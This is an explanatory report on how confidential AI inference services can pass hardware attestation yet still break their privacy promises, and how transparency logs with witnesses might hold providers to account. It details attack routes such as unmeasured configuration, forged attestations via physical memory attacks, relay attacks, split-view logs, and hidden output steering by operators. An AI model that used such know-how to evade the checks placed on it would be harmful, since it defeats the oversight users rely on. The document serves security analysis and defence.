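| Random paths through the calculation | That nobody can forge the intermediate values | That the answer did not come from a very different model | Milliseconds per answer | Most of the weights; the provider sees the prompt |
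| Fingerprints of intermediate values | A checker who has the model | That the answer came from this model, at this precision | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Nothing from the checker, who needs the weights and the prompt |
| Tests of answers alone | The tester | Crude substitutions at best | None | The weights; the provider sees the prompt |

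## How can a service pass verification and still break its promises?

The clinic in the Brightwater example can check an attestation before it sends any notes. But a valid attestation shows only that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain measurement, and Brightwater's promise is about what happens to the notes afterwards. Since 2025, auditors and attackers have found several services that could pass the check and still break their promises.

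### Inputs outside the measurement

Trail of Bits, an outside firm, looked for such gaps in Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages, before it launched. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues. Eight were high-severity, meaning an attacker could have used them to bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and gave a reason for each.

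One defect was that Meta's servers read some configuration files after the chip had taken the measurement, so the measurement stayed the same whatever the files contained. The files held environment variables, which are settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts, and some of these can make the program load extra code. A dishonest Meta employee could have used them to add code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server. Meta now blocks the dangerous variables and limits the characters that variables may contain.

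The servers also accepted unmeasured descriptions of their hardware. The operating system inside a TEE gets its list of available devices from ACPI tables supplied by the host, the software outside the TEE. A false table could describe a device with access to memory that should be off limits. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks signatures on the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

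Google Cloud has the same gap as Meta, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Google passes these tables to customers' TEEs through an unmeasured channel and publishes no signed reference values for them. It publishes its boot firmware but not the source, and outsiders can't rebuild it. The essay concludes that Google could put a backdoor into any TEE it hosts, but offers no evidence that it has done so.

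Another defect in WhatsApp's system concerned the attestation itself. AMD, which made the processors, regularly fixes security holes in their firmware, so a phone needs to check whether a server has the latest fixes. WhatsApp's app checked the patch level, but it took the number from the attestation report, where vulnerable old firmware could insert a false one. The app now compares the number with a certificate signed by AMD.

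WhatsApp's attestations also never expired, because they contained no timestamp and no random number like the clinic's $n$ in the Brightwater example. Someone who broke into one server once could have kept its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the attestation.

A log of measurements would not have revealed any of these defects, because every entry would have been correct. Trail of Bits found them by studying the system itself, and thinks tests with faulty or malicious inputs would have caught many of them. It expects other TEE services to have similar defects.

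### The right program with the wrong behaviour

Kang's research group looked at AI services more widely. In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, the group audited six TEE-based inference systems and identified nine recurring classes of failure. Kang gives three examples of things that could be wrong even though verification passed:

- **The model.** The server could run a different model from the one the user had approved.
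- **The generation settings.** Nobody checked the settings that control how the model chooses its words.
- **The link between processors.** Nothing showed that the attested CPU and the attested GPU had worked on the same request.

A large model runs on both a CPU and a GPU, and each produces its own evidence, so a verifier also needs to check the link between them. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) explains that this check rules out a proxy between the two chips that logs the traffic. Some services don't supply enough evidence for the check. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of ratings of private inference services, gives its lowest grade to one whose attestations include neither the GPU's evidence nor a hash of the software configuration.

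Kang adds that an approved program could return the correct answer and also write the prompt to a log outside the TEE, and its measurement would still match.

A provider can fix the first failure by tying the weights to the server. Tinfoil (2026) does this with a tool called Modelwrap, which publishes a commitment to the weights, binds the commitment to the inference server, and lets the client check it on every request. In February 2026, Tinfoil said it had seen no other inference provider offer this guarantee.

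But even the right weights don't determine the answer. Before the model sees the clinic's question, Brightwater can add a system prompt or documents from a database. Afterwards, a filter can change or block the reply. In between, software turns the model's scores for possible next words into probabilities and picks a word, and Brightwater can adjust those probabilities too. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the adjustment as

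$$P_{\text{served}}(w) \;\propto\; P_{\text{model}}(w)\, e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is a bonus for the word $w$ and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Suppose the clinic asks for a supplier of blood-pressure monitors. Without a bonus, the model would name company A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Brightwater has a deal with B, so it gives B a bonus that triples its probability before normalisation ($\lambda s = \ln 3$) and gives the others none. The three values become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 1.6, gives about 31, 56 and 13 per cent. B is now the most likely answer, but the hash of the model's weights has not changed.

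Camargo calls this "probability placement" and doesn't claim that any provider does it, but it is technically easy. Some systems for watermarking AI text already shift word probabilities in a similar way, for a harmless purpose.

Camargo also proves that nobody can identify such a policy from the answers alone. Let $Q$ be any set of probabilities that uses only words the model could already have produced. Then the bonus

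$$\lambda s(w) = \ln \frac{Q(w)}{P_{\text{model}}(w)}$$

makes the service produce exactly $Q$. A different model, with no bonus at all, could also produce $Q$. So if the clinic notices a preference for B, it can't tell whether the cause lies in the weights or in software added later. This also limits what Brightwater's safety score is worth. If the tests ran without the bonus, or with a stricter system prompt, the score describes a system that the clinic never used.

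To close this gap, Brightwater has to measure the whole configuration. When its server starts, it could compute

$$c = H\big(H(\text{weights}) \,\|\, H(\text{system prompt}) \,\|\, H(\text{filters}) \,\|\, H(\text{word-choice settings})\big)$$

and include $c$ in the attestation alongside its public key. The measured program must also refuse to change any of these later. The clinic and the law firm could then confirm that they had the same configuration, and an auditor could confirm that it was the one that earned the safety score. Some settings vary with each request, such as the amount of randomness in the answer or the documents the server retrieves. These belong in a signed receipt for each answer.

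The hash of a secret system prompt shows only that the prompt hasn't changed, not what it contains. A service could therefore pass verification even if its prompt includes an instruction to favour a particular company.

### Failures in operation

In November 2026, Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell TEE-based inference, suffered break-ins for very different reasons.

Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after the canary investigation. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE didn't protect. Proper use of the TEE should have stopped the theft. Somebody had already reported similar problems, with Phala's production traffic passing through software left in a bypass mode. Without OpenRouter, the company lost most of its traffic,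 which had been 40 to 75 billion tokens a day.

A log of software releases would not have exposed the server that bypassed its protection, because such a log doesn't cover how each machine runs. A log of every machine's attestations might have helped, since a server like that shouldn't be able to produce a normal attestation. But an auditor would notice the missing entry only if they knew that the server existed and handled customers' prompts.

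Client enforcement would have protected customers better, but most of Phala's customers came through OpenRouter, and a customer behind a gateway doesn't connect to the server directly. Either somebody has to do the check for the customer, or the gateway has to pass on the evidence and an encrypted connection it can't read.

Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the interface customers use to manage their protected machines. The company found and fixed it on 1 June. An attacker had used the flaw to add a start-up script to some of the machines, and the script may have read secrets that the machines had decrypted. Phala advised the affected customers to replace the machines and change the secrets. If the measurement covered such scripts, a client comparing it with the approved value would have seen a difference; otherwise, the attestation would have looked normal.

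At NEAR AI, the TEE was on and the software was the approved version. One flaw was in SGLang, the open-source program NEAR AI used to run its models. It has an administrative function that can run code and should be protected by a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let outsiders reach the function, and an attacker did so between 6 and 8 November.

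NEAR AI says that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on one server as it processed them. The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents running outside any TEE. The company found no sign of access to stored private conversations. It fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to SGLang's developers.

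The chip had measured the program when it loaded, before the attacker took it over, so the measurement still matched. An inclusion proof for the approved version would also have been valid, and that version was the one NEAR AI had published. NEAR AI says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software inside.

Publication did give outsiders a chance to prevent the break-in. NEAR AI's code and configuration were public, so anyone could see that the password was missing. Volunteer reviewers had noted this in August but hadn't found the rest of the attacker's route. After the break-in, a dated log could show which versions had the flaw and when they ran, which would help the company decide whom to warn. But the log can't show whether anyone exploited the flaw, because a break-in doesn't create a new release.

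Canaries can catch such failures because they react to what happens to a prompt, regardless of what the attestation shows. OpenRouter is adapting the researchers' tests for its own use.

### Physical attacks on the chips

All of this assumes that the chip's signature is genuine. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that somebody with access to a server could forge it. The essay from Ritual's employee compares the two attacks:

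| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Time needed | Technology affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Intel SGX, with the older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | About $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Intel TDX, with DDR5 memory |

Both recover a signing key by attaching equipment to the server's memory. TEE.fail then forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard verification accepted it at the highest level of trust.

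Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD planned no firmware update. According to the essay, Intel can't fix the weakness in its memory encryption with an update, so the weakness will remain for as long as the hardware is in use.

Phala, responding as an operator, stressed that the attacker needs direct access to a running server. Phala (2025) told customers they were fully protected and needed to do nothing, but conceded that an attestation doesn't prove where a program is running.

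That concession matters for accountability because the attacker could be the company that made the promise. A large cloud company's guards, cameras and locked server rooms make an attack by an outsider with a briefcase of equipment unlikely. But if Brightwater owns its machines, it has the access that the attack requires. It could take a key from one processor, run a program that stores every prompt, and use the key to add validly signed attestations to the log that falsely state it is running the approved program.

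Renting the machines makes this harder, because Brightwater would need the cloud company's help. Rezabek (2026) notes that in an ordinary cloud, the companies involved are either the same company or have contracts they can enforce in court. The clinic would still need evidence that the machine is in that cloud. Microsoft's attestation service signs statements about TEEs on its own cloud. But the essay says an ordinary Intel attestation from a Google Cloud machine carries no Google signature showing that the machine belongs to Google. Someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same.

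Intel has designed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The company that controls a server signs a statement about the identity of its processor, and the client checks this along with the attestation. Resetting the processor after a suspected key theft changes its identity, so the old endorsement no longer applies. Intel had not yet released the tools for this when the essay appeared. Meta took the simpler step of restricting which processors WhatsApp accepts. This stops an outsider from using a key from some other machine, but it doesn't protect users against Meta itself.

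Dated log entries also help a little. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog that supports confidential computing, argues that the technology's guarantees last only a limited time because researchers keep finding new weaknesses. Suppose Brightwater presents an attestation dated 2024 in a 2027 court case. Somebody could have forged it with a key extracted in between. If the attestation had been in a public log since 2024, a forger would have needed to extract the key by then, before the attack was public, which is less likely.

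### Reaching the wrong machine

A client can also check a genuine attestation from a genuine server but send its data somewhere else. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestations to the standard protocol for encrypted web connections.

The key comparison in step 5 of the Brightwater example is meant to stop such a diversion, called a relay. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented relays. The weakness is rated high severity and affects WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast. The random number that Meta added after its audit does not prevent a relay, because a relay uses a fresh attestation.

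An IETF working group is using formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a design has the properties it should, as it writes standards for these connections. A public log would not detect a relay, because the attestation is real and its measurement is in the log.

The route back to the customer can also be unsafe. Miller describes a flaw in Venice, a service that resells private inference from NEAR AI and Phala. The TEE encrypts each answer with a key that is supposed to belong to the customer, but the key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it. An insider at Venice, or somebody who broke in, could substitute another key and read the answers. The attestation covers the TEE but does not verify whose key it receives.

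### What would close the gaps?

Some remedies are routine engineering, like the fixes Meta made after its audit. Trail of Bits considers reproducible builds necessary for independent review, although Meta has found full reproducibility hard to achieve. But someone still has to find the flaw, and the break-in happened even though NEAR AI's code was already public.

Using more operators can help enforce some promises while making others harder to keep. The essay by Ritual's employee points out that if several independent companies run the same computation, one honest company is enough to expose a wrong answer. That would make it harder for Brightwater to substitute a cheaper model, if the computation is repeatable. But each additional company that receives the clinic's notes is another place they can leak from.

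Providers that keep their code secret need a different approach. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the audit inside attested software. The audit program examines the secret code and issues a certificate that gives the code's hash, the audit's settings and the verdicts. A client can then accept any server whose measurement has a certificate, and one certificate covers every machine that runs the same code. In older schemes, a trusted third party signed a statement about the code, but the signature didn't prove that the party had inspected it. The new certificate proves that a known inspection took place, though the inspection can still miss problems. For example, an automated audit that didn't check for missing passwords would have passed NEAR AI's configuration.

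A mathematical proof about the program covers every possible run within its assumptions, while human auditors and tests examine only some runs. Kang's group is trying this approach in a project called Confine.

**Verity** is an inference service designed for formal verification. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. The proofs establish that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it goes back through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. This rules out leaks between requests through reused memory. A language model stores intermediate results in memory as it writes, and a program that reuses the memory might leave some of them behind. Part of one patient's record could then affect the answer to somebody else's question, even if the program used only memory it was allowed to use.

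**Bastion**, which the group developed with the company Intrinsic Technologies, starts from an existing, unmodified program called llama2.c, a small program for running Llama models. It proves that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can send output only through one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the layout of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

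If Brightwater had a proof that its program cannot write prompts to disk, it could log the proof next to the program's measurement. A computer could then check the proof. Without one, a person has to read the code carefully to confirm the same thing. MiniMax's link scanner could not have stored links if it had run inside a program with this property.

The proofs cover much less than a commercial service. GLM-5.1, the model in Pour Demain's confidential-computing test, has about 744 billion weights, roughly a hundred times as many as Llama-2-7B. The software that serves such a model is also far more complicated than llama2.c, because it has to spread the work over several GPUs and handle many customers at once. Bastion's guarantee ends at the private channel, so any program that reads from that channel needs its own. A proof about software also assumes that the chip runs the software as written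 and signs only true measurements. Someone with physical access and $1,000 of equipment may be able to violate that assumption.

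## Who runs the log, and how would a dishonest operator be caught?

If Brightwater runs its own log, it can deceive the law firm without attacking a chip. Suppose the log holds eight approved builds, and Brightwater wants to read the firm's prompts for an afternoon. It prepares two versions of the ninth entry. The version it shows the law firm records a special build that saves every prompt, while the version it shows everybody else records a routine security update.

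Brightwater signs a checkpoint for each list, one with root $R_9'$ and the other with root $R_9$. The law firm's software receives an attestation for the special build, an inclusion proof that leads to $R_9'$, and a consistency proof from the $R_8$ it saved last week. All three are valid, because the special build is in the firm's list and the first eight entries haven't changed. The clinic's checks against the other list also succeed. A researcher who downloads the log gets the clean list and finds nothing wrong.

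This is a split view, and Brightwater can't easily undo it. No consistency proof can connect $R_9'$ to a later version of the public list, so Brightwater has to maintain a separate log for the law firm for as long as the firm's software keeps $R_9'$. Anyone who obtains both checkpoints can prove the fraud, because Brightwater has signed two different roots for a log of nine entries. Anybody with Brightwater's public key can confirm this without trusting the person who found the checkpoints.

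### Comparing checkpoints

Users could look for split views by exchanging checkpoints, a practice called gossip. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, notes that gossip requires broad participation. A thousand other customers could compare checkpoints every hour and find nothing, because they all see the clean list. The law firm has to take part too, over a channel that Brightwater doesn't control. Few customers are likely to arrange this, and those who do may discover the fraud only after sending their prompts.

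A witness makes the comparison on everyone's behalf, before customers rely on the checkpoint. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several witness operators follow, sets out the steps:

1. Brightwater's log sends the witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks Brightwater's signature and compares the old size with its own record.
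3. It checks the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new checkpoint, then returns a signature with the time on it.

If Brightwater gets $R_9$ signed and later submits $R_9'$, the witness finds a different root for the same log size and refuses to sign it. It may also keep the request as evidence.

The witness has to store only one checkpoint per log, so the work is cheap enough for organisations to offer it free. The witness never reads the entries, so monitors still have to, but the witnesses' signatures give monitors some assurance that they are reading the same log as customers.

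Witnesses protect the law firm only if the firm's software requires their signatures. The software therefore needs a list of the witnesses' public keys and a rule, such as "at least three of these five must sign", which it can apply offline.

### How many have to collude?

Under a three-of-five rule, Brightwater needs three signatures on each of its two lists. That makes six signatures from five witnesses, so at least one witness must sign both. One accomplice is enough, because Brightwater can show two of the honest witnesses only the special list and the other two only the clean one, while the accomplice signs both. The four honest witnesses have followed the protocol, since each saw a single list that grew properly.

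Two of the five can be offline without stopping anything. If a third fails, customers won't accept new checkpoints from Brightwater, but they can keep using builds whose proofs already carry three signatures, unless their software also requires recent signatures.

In general, with $n$ witnesses and a rule that requires $k$ signatures, honest witnesses sign one list each and dishonest ones can sign both. If $d$ are dishonest, Brightwater can collect up to $n + d$ signatures and needs $2k$, so the fraud requires

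$$d \ge 2k - n$$

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Outages the rule tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 7 |

Adding witnesses doesn't help if the rule still requires only a bare majority. Rasmus (2025) worked through the 8-of-15 case on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log project. Seven honest witnesses sign one list, seven others sign a conflicting list, and a single compromised device supplies the eighth signature on both.

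On the same list, Möller calculated which rules stay safe if every witness the rule can do without is dishonest, not just offline. Such rules must satisfy $k > 2n/3$, which means requiring four of five witnesses, or all three of three. A rule that meets this standard therefore can't tolerate any outage with fewer than four witnesses. For Brightwater's customers, four of five looks like the better choice. It tolerates one fewer outage but raises the number of accomplices a dishonest operator needs from one to three.

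Customers can require fewer witness signatures if monitors require more. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives the example of ten witness operators and customers who accept any three signatures. Brightwater could then split the view without an accomplice by taking one list to three witnesses and another list to three others. To prevent this, Valsorda would have monitors obtain signatures from at least eight of the ten. Any group of three and any group of eight must share at least one witness, and an honest witness in both groups would refuse to sign the second list. Monitors can wait for a slow witness more easily than customers can.

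Monitors also need to check the time on the signatures. Otherwise Brightwater could leave the log intact but keep showing them last month's checkpoint. How monitors should collect their extra signatures is still unsettled, and the witness protocol has only a placeholder for it.

### Who runs witnesses in 2026?

The arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent, which is hard to arrange at present. The Witness Network maintains lists of logs that participating witnesses pick up automatically, but many of the witnesses are for testing. Transparency.dev lists two run by TrustFabric, a team at Google, one for development and one for staging (a rehearsal for real use). The team was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists a testing witness and a staging one. *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a staging witness from Geomys, Valsorda's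 open-source maintenance company. It has automatic monitoring but no alarm that would wake anyone.

Sigsum has a set of witnesses for production use, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, concedes that all three have the same parent company. TrustFabric has also placed 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses with custodians around the world. Distributing them guards against a custodian who tampers with a device, but Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that trust in all of them depends on a single team's reputation. It would be safer to count the 15 devices as one witness in the formula.

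The witness rule in Valsorda's own demonstration is weaker than it looks. Geomys runs a small server that publishes people's encryption keys, and its log needs signatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys itself. With a two-of-three rule, an operator needs only one dishonest witness to show different users different versions of the log, so Geomys could do it without outside help. That hardly matters for a demonstration on test infrastructure. But if Brightwater copied the arrangement, with itself as one of the witnesses, its customers would be trusting Brightwater not to show them different logs.

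### Four kinds of operator

A provider can run its own log, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple names no outside witness in its announcement, but it already has an unaffiliated observer monitor its inspection of new PCC servers, so inviting outsiders to countersign the log seems a small further step. Users' best protection against a split view is probably anonymous routing, since Apple would have to show a false log to people at random, and one of them might be a researcher looking for it. Brightwater's customers don't have this protection because Brightwater knows them by name.

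An outside company can run the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes Cloudflare as keeping the logs for WhatsApp's AI system, so Meta would need Cloudflare's help, but no one else's, to hide an entry. Relying on one company also means that an outage there can stop the service. The app requires a list of withdrawn versions signed by Cloudflare, and Meta says each signature expires after 24 hours. If Cloudflare stopped signing, WhatsApp's private AI features would stop working within about a day.

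More witnesses couldn't do much for this log as it stands, because it offers no consistency proofs for them to check. Cloudflare could probably add these proofs, since it already builds a verifiable append-only log to protect the encryption keys of messaging systems such as WhatsApp, according to its *Key Transparency Auditor*.

The app also has to read the outside company's signatures correctly. Trail of Bits reported a high-severity finding that WhatsApp's system did not enforce the log's namespaces, which separate types of entry. The app might therefore have accepted an entry logged for one purpose as valid for another. Meta says clients now reject a proof from the wrong namespace.

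**A public body or consortium** could run the log. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, runs certificate logs and, in *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, invites every publicly trusted certificate authority to use them. The nearest equivalent among AI services is Tinfoil's use of Sigstore's shared log. AI companies could also set up a log together, though members with similar secrets might be reluctant to expose one another. Including customers or universities among the operators would help.

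NEAR AI records changes to its approved software on Base, a public blockchain. Many computers keep copies of the chain, so it is hard to show one customer a different history from the others. But most customers would read the chain through someone else's server instead of keeping a copy, and that server could return false data.

The ratings site *Is private inference real yet?* counts the on-chain record in NEAR AI's favour but also lists gaps. The chain had no entry for the public key of the system that manages NEAR AI's encryption keys, so outsiders couldn't use it to check that key. NEAR AI had also not given its gateway a list of approved software, so the gateway would accept any TEE with up-to-date security. A client called hermes-agent made up for this with its own list of approved versions, and it refuses to connect to a changed version until somebody has reviewed it. It also compares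 the name of the model that answers with the name of the one requested, which doesn't require a blockchain. On 5 May 2026 this check caught the service substituting a Qwen model for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The four arrangements also differ in who can keep an entry out, what happens if the operator gives up, and who pays:

| Who runs the log | Who must collude to split the view, if there are no witnesses? | Who can refuse an entry? | What if the operator quits? | Who usually pays? |
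|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Nobody else | The provider | The log may disappear along with the company whose conduct it records | The provider |
| An outside company | The provider and that company | That company | The provider needs a new log, and clients need its key | The provider |
| A public body or consortium | The provider and that body | That body, under its admission rules | Another member or a volunteer may take over | Members, donors or taxpayers |
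| A blockchain | The provider and the chain's operators, or the server through which a customer reads it | The chain's operators | The chain continues while others run it | Whoever submits an entry, through fees |

Whoever runs the log can refuse entries. If Brightwater runs the only log, it can keep out the university laboratory's measurement of a 91 per cent refusal rate, which is lower than Brightwater's 98 per cent. If an outside company runs it, that company can block Brightwater's releases by refusing to log them, since customers' software won't accept an unlogged build. A government could order the company to do so. Listing two acceptable logs, as Sigsum's production policy does, reduces this risk, but monitors then have to watch both, because Brightwater could put a special build in whichever one nobody reads.

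Brightwater could reasonably run its own log of releases if independent witnesses signed it and outsiders kept full copies. The witnesses would make it hard for Brightwater to show different versions of the log to different people, and the copies would still exist if the company closed. Critics' findings would still have to go in a log that Brightwater doesn't control.

### When an honest log fails

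Logs can also fail when the operator is honest. In 2021 a single bit flipped in Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The log had already signed a root that included the damaged hash, so the signed root no longer matched the entries, and repairing the hash would have produced a different root from the one signed. DigiCert had to retire the log and start a replacement. IPng Networks also lists a certificate log that it retired because of a software bug.

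Other closures are routine, because operators divide certificate logs by expiry date so that they can shut down a section once its certificates have expired. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reported one such shutdown in January, after the log had run with 100 per cent uptime. Its archive is available as a torrent, so people can download it from one another instead of depending on a single server.

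Operators don't always keep old records online. Messages by Cubit and McPherrin (2024) show that Let's Encrypt deleted the earlier sections of three logs when it moved them to a revised specification. In the same discussion, Censys, a company that scans the internet, said it was copying certificate logs and was ready to copy the new ones.

If somebody kept a signed checkpoint, an auditor can check any copy of the log against it, even a stranger's, so it matters little who holds the copy.

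The web can survive the loss of a log because Chrome requires certificates to carry timestamps from at least two logs, and because certificates soon expire. AI records may have to last much longer, since a patient might sue the clinic over a faulty summary years after Brightwater's model wrote it.

### What to keep for a check in ten years

The attestation alone won't be enough for that lawsuit. An auditor would also need:

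- **The chip maker's certificates.** For an AMD processor, these link the individual chip's key to an intermediate key and then to AMD's root key. The auditor also needs the lists of revoked keys and the minimum firmware versions that applied at the time. For an NVIDIA GPU, the archive should include the GPU's own attestation and the reference values that NVIDIA supplies for its firmware and drivers.
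- **The evidence from the log.** This means the entry, its inclusion proof, the checkpoint with the witnesses' signatures, all the public keys, and the rule that the clinic's software applied.
- **The files behind the hashes.** Without the program and, ideally, its source code and build tools, the auditor can confirm the measurement but can't find out what the program did. The same applies to the model's weights and system prompt.
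- **The link to the conversation.** The auditor needs the clinic's random number and the server's public key to tie the attestation to the connection, and a signed receipt to tie it to the summary.

Meta's servers already send some of this with each attestation, including AMD's certificates for the chip and the intermediate key, the log signatures, and the list of withdrawn versions. But AMD's root key, its list of revoked intermediate keys, and the minimum firmware versions are built into the WhatsApp app, so an archivist would also have to save the right version of the app. Sigsum deals with part of this problem by giving each set of verification rules a permanent name. Rudberg explains that the rules in a set should never change after release, so a proof that passes today will still pass later under the same name.

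Brightwater has little incentive to preserve evidence against itself, and a chip maker may withdraw old reference values. The clinic's software should therefore save the whole bundle when it connects.

The signatures may not stay secure for that long. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the public can't tell whether the signatures on logs or attestations are affected. The companies said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency.

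Log designers have begun to adopt one of those standards, ML-DSA. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines two types of witness signature, the widely used Ed25519 and the newer ML-DSA-44, and the witness protocol recommends ML-DSA-44. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) gives the size of the newer signatures as 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the smallest current ones. For a checkpoint signed by the log and four witnesses, the total would rise from 320 bytes to about 12 kilobytes. The increase is small for a release that customers check once, but noticeable if every answer carries its own proof.

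The log's new signatures could also help if somebody learns to forge the chip's older ones. As with stolen chip keys, a dated entry can show that an attestation existed before the forgery became possible, provided that the checkpoint's signatures are still secure. If the checkpoint had only older signatures and those could be forged too, an auditor would have to rely on copies that several independent parties had saved at the time.

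## What does publishing reveal, and what does it cost?

The independent copies that protect a log's history also make it impossible to withdraw anything published there. Brightwater therefore has to decide what to keep private before it adds an entry. Most designs log hashes instead of documents, which hides a model's weights very well but still leaks other information.

### What a log of hashes gives away

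Every entry has a date. Five new builds in a week suggest that Brightwater is about to launch something, and the hash of a new model may appear in the log weeks before the announcement. The dates can also help attackers. If somebody discloses a flaw in an open-source program that Brightwater uses, attackers can be fairly sure that Brightwater is still running the flawed version until a new entry appears.

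An attestation describes the processor and its firmware, and it may identify the individual chip. A full log of a year's attestations would show roughly how many machines Brightwater has and which lack the latest security fixes. Tinfoil avoids this by logging only a hash of each attestation.

A log with one entry per answer would also show how busy the service is from minute to minute. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that someone who compares the timing of known requests with the traffic on a machine may be able to identify users.

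Anyone can download a popular open model, hash it and look for that hash in Brightwater's log. If Brightwater advertises its own medical model but serves an unmodified open one, a match would reveal this. Customers might welcome that leak, but Brightwater could easily avoid it, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

The most serious problem is content that somebody can guess. Suppose Brightwater logs the hash of every prompt, and the clinic sends "Summarise the notes for patient 4821". A stranger who knows the clinic's usual wording can hash that sentence with all 10,000 four-digit numbers in a fraction of a second and see which result is in the log. If the model's answer is "yes" or "no", two guesses are enough. Longer texts are harder to guess. NCC Group noted that the log Cloudflare keeps for WhatsApp includes hashes of the instructions given to the language model. If a log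 holds a plain hash of such a text, anyone who obtains a leaked copy can check that it is genuine.

To prevent guessing, Brightwater can log a commitment that mixes in a random number $r$, say 256 bits long:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, \text{prompt})$$

The stranger now also has to guess $r$, which has $2^{256}$ possible values for each of the 10,000 sentences. To prove later what the prompt was, the clinic reveals $r$ and the text, and anyone can recompute $c$. Brightwater needs a new $r$ for every entry, or identical prompts would produce identical commitments and readers could see the repetition. Someone also has to keep $r$, because without it nobody can prove what the entry contains.

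The random number $r$ protects other customers too. An inclusion proof contains the hash of the neighbouring entry, so the law firm's proof might include the hash of the clinic's prompt. Without $r$, the firm could test guesses about that prompt even if Brightwater never published the full list.

### Names that can't be taken back

Older logs have also exposed names. Logging a web certificate publishes the host names it covers. A company that obtains a certificate for an unannounced product's website reveals the product to everyone who watches the logs, and attackers can use a name like "payroll-test" to choose a target. Companies can hide individual names by requesting one certificate that covers every address under their domain, but they have to do this before the names are logged.

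Sigstore's default procedure for signing software puts the signer's email address in a public log, even if the signer has hidden that address on GitHub, according to the project's blog. An example search for one address found 112 entries. Removing an entry from the original log would no longer help much, because others have copied the log. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced a public copy of the whole log that researchers can easily search.

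Brightwater could make the same mistake with labels. If it keeps a separate configuration for each customer and names the entries after the customers, it publishes its customer list. It should use random labels and sign releases with a company account rather than an employee's.

### Permanence and the right to erasure

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets people ask a company to delete or correct data about them, but an append-only log can't delete anything without breaking its own proofs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed the same conflict for blockchains in July 2026. Part of its guidance excludes chains that a single organisation runs for itself, though the EDPB suggested that the safeguards could be useful there too. The GDPR itself applies regardless of the technology used.

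Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting personal data, and it must plan for erasure before it writes anything to the chain. A hash of personal data is still personal data, and a hash made without a secret or random number generally doesn't protect it well enough for a public chain. The EDPB advises companies to keep the data itself off the chain. Anything they must record permanently should only prove that the data existed, as a commitment does. The EDPB's report on the public consultation (2026) lists, among the misreadings it received, the view that immutability overrides the GDPR.

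Erasure then works by deleting what the entry refers to. Say a patient asks the clinic to remove a summary. If everyone who holds the notes, the summary and $r$ deletes them, $c$ stays in the log as a meaningless number and the proofs for other entries still work. But the patient can no longer use the entry to show what the summary said, which might have helped in a lawsuit.

It therefore matters who holds $r$. If Brightwater keeps the only copy, it can destroy evidence against itself and present the deletion as compliance. Under a ZDR promise, it shouldn't keep the text anyway. Its server could choose $r$ inside the TEE, log the commitment, send $r$ to the clinic with the summary, and delete its own copies of both. The clinic would then decide when to delete $r$ and break the link.

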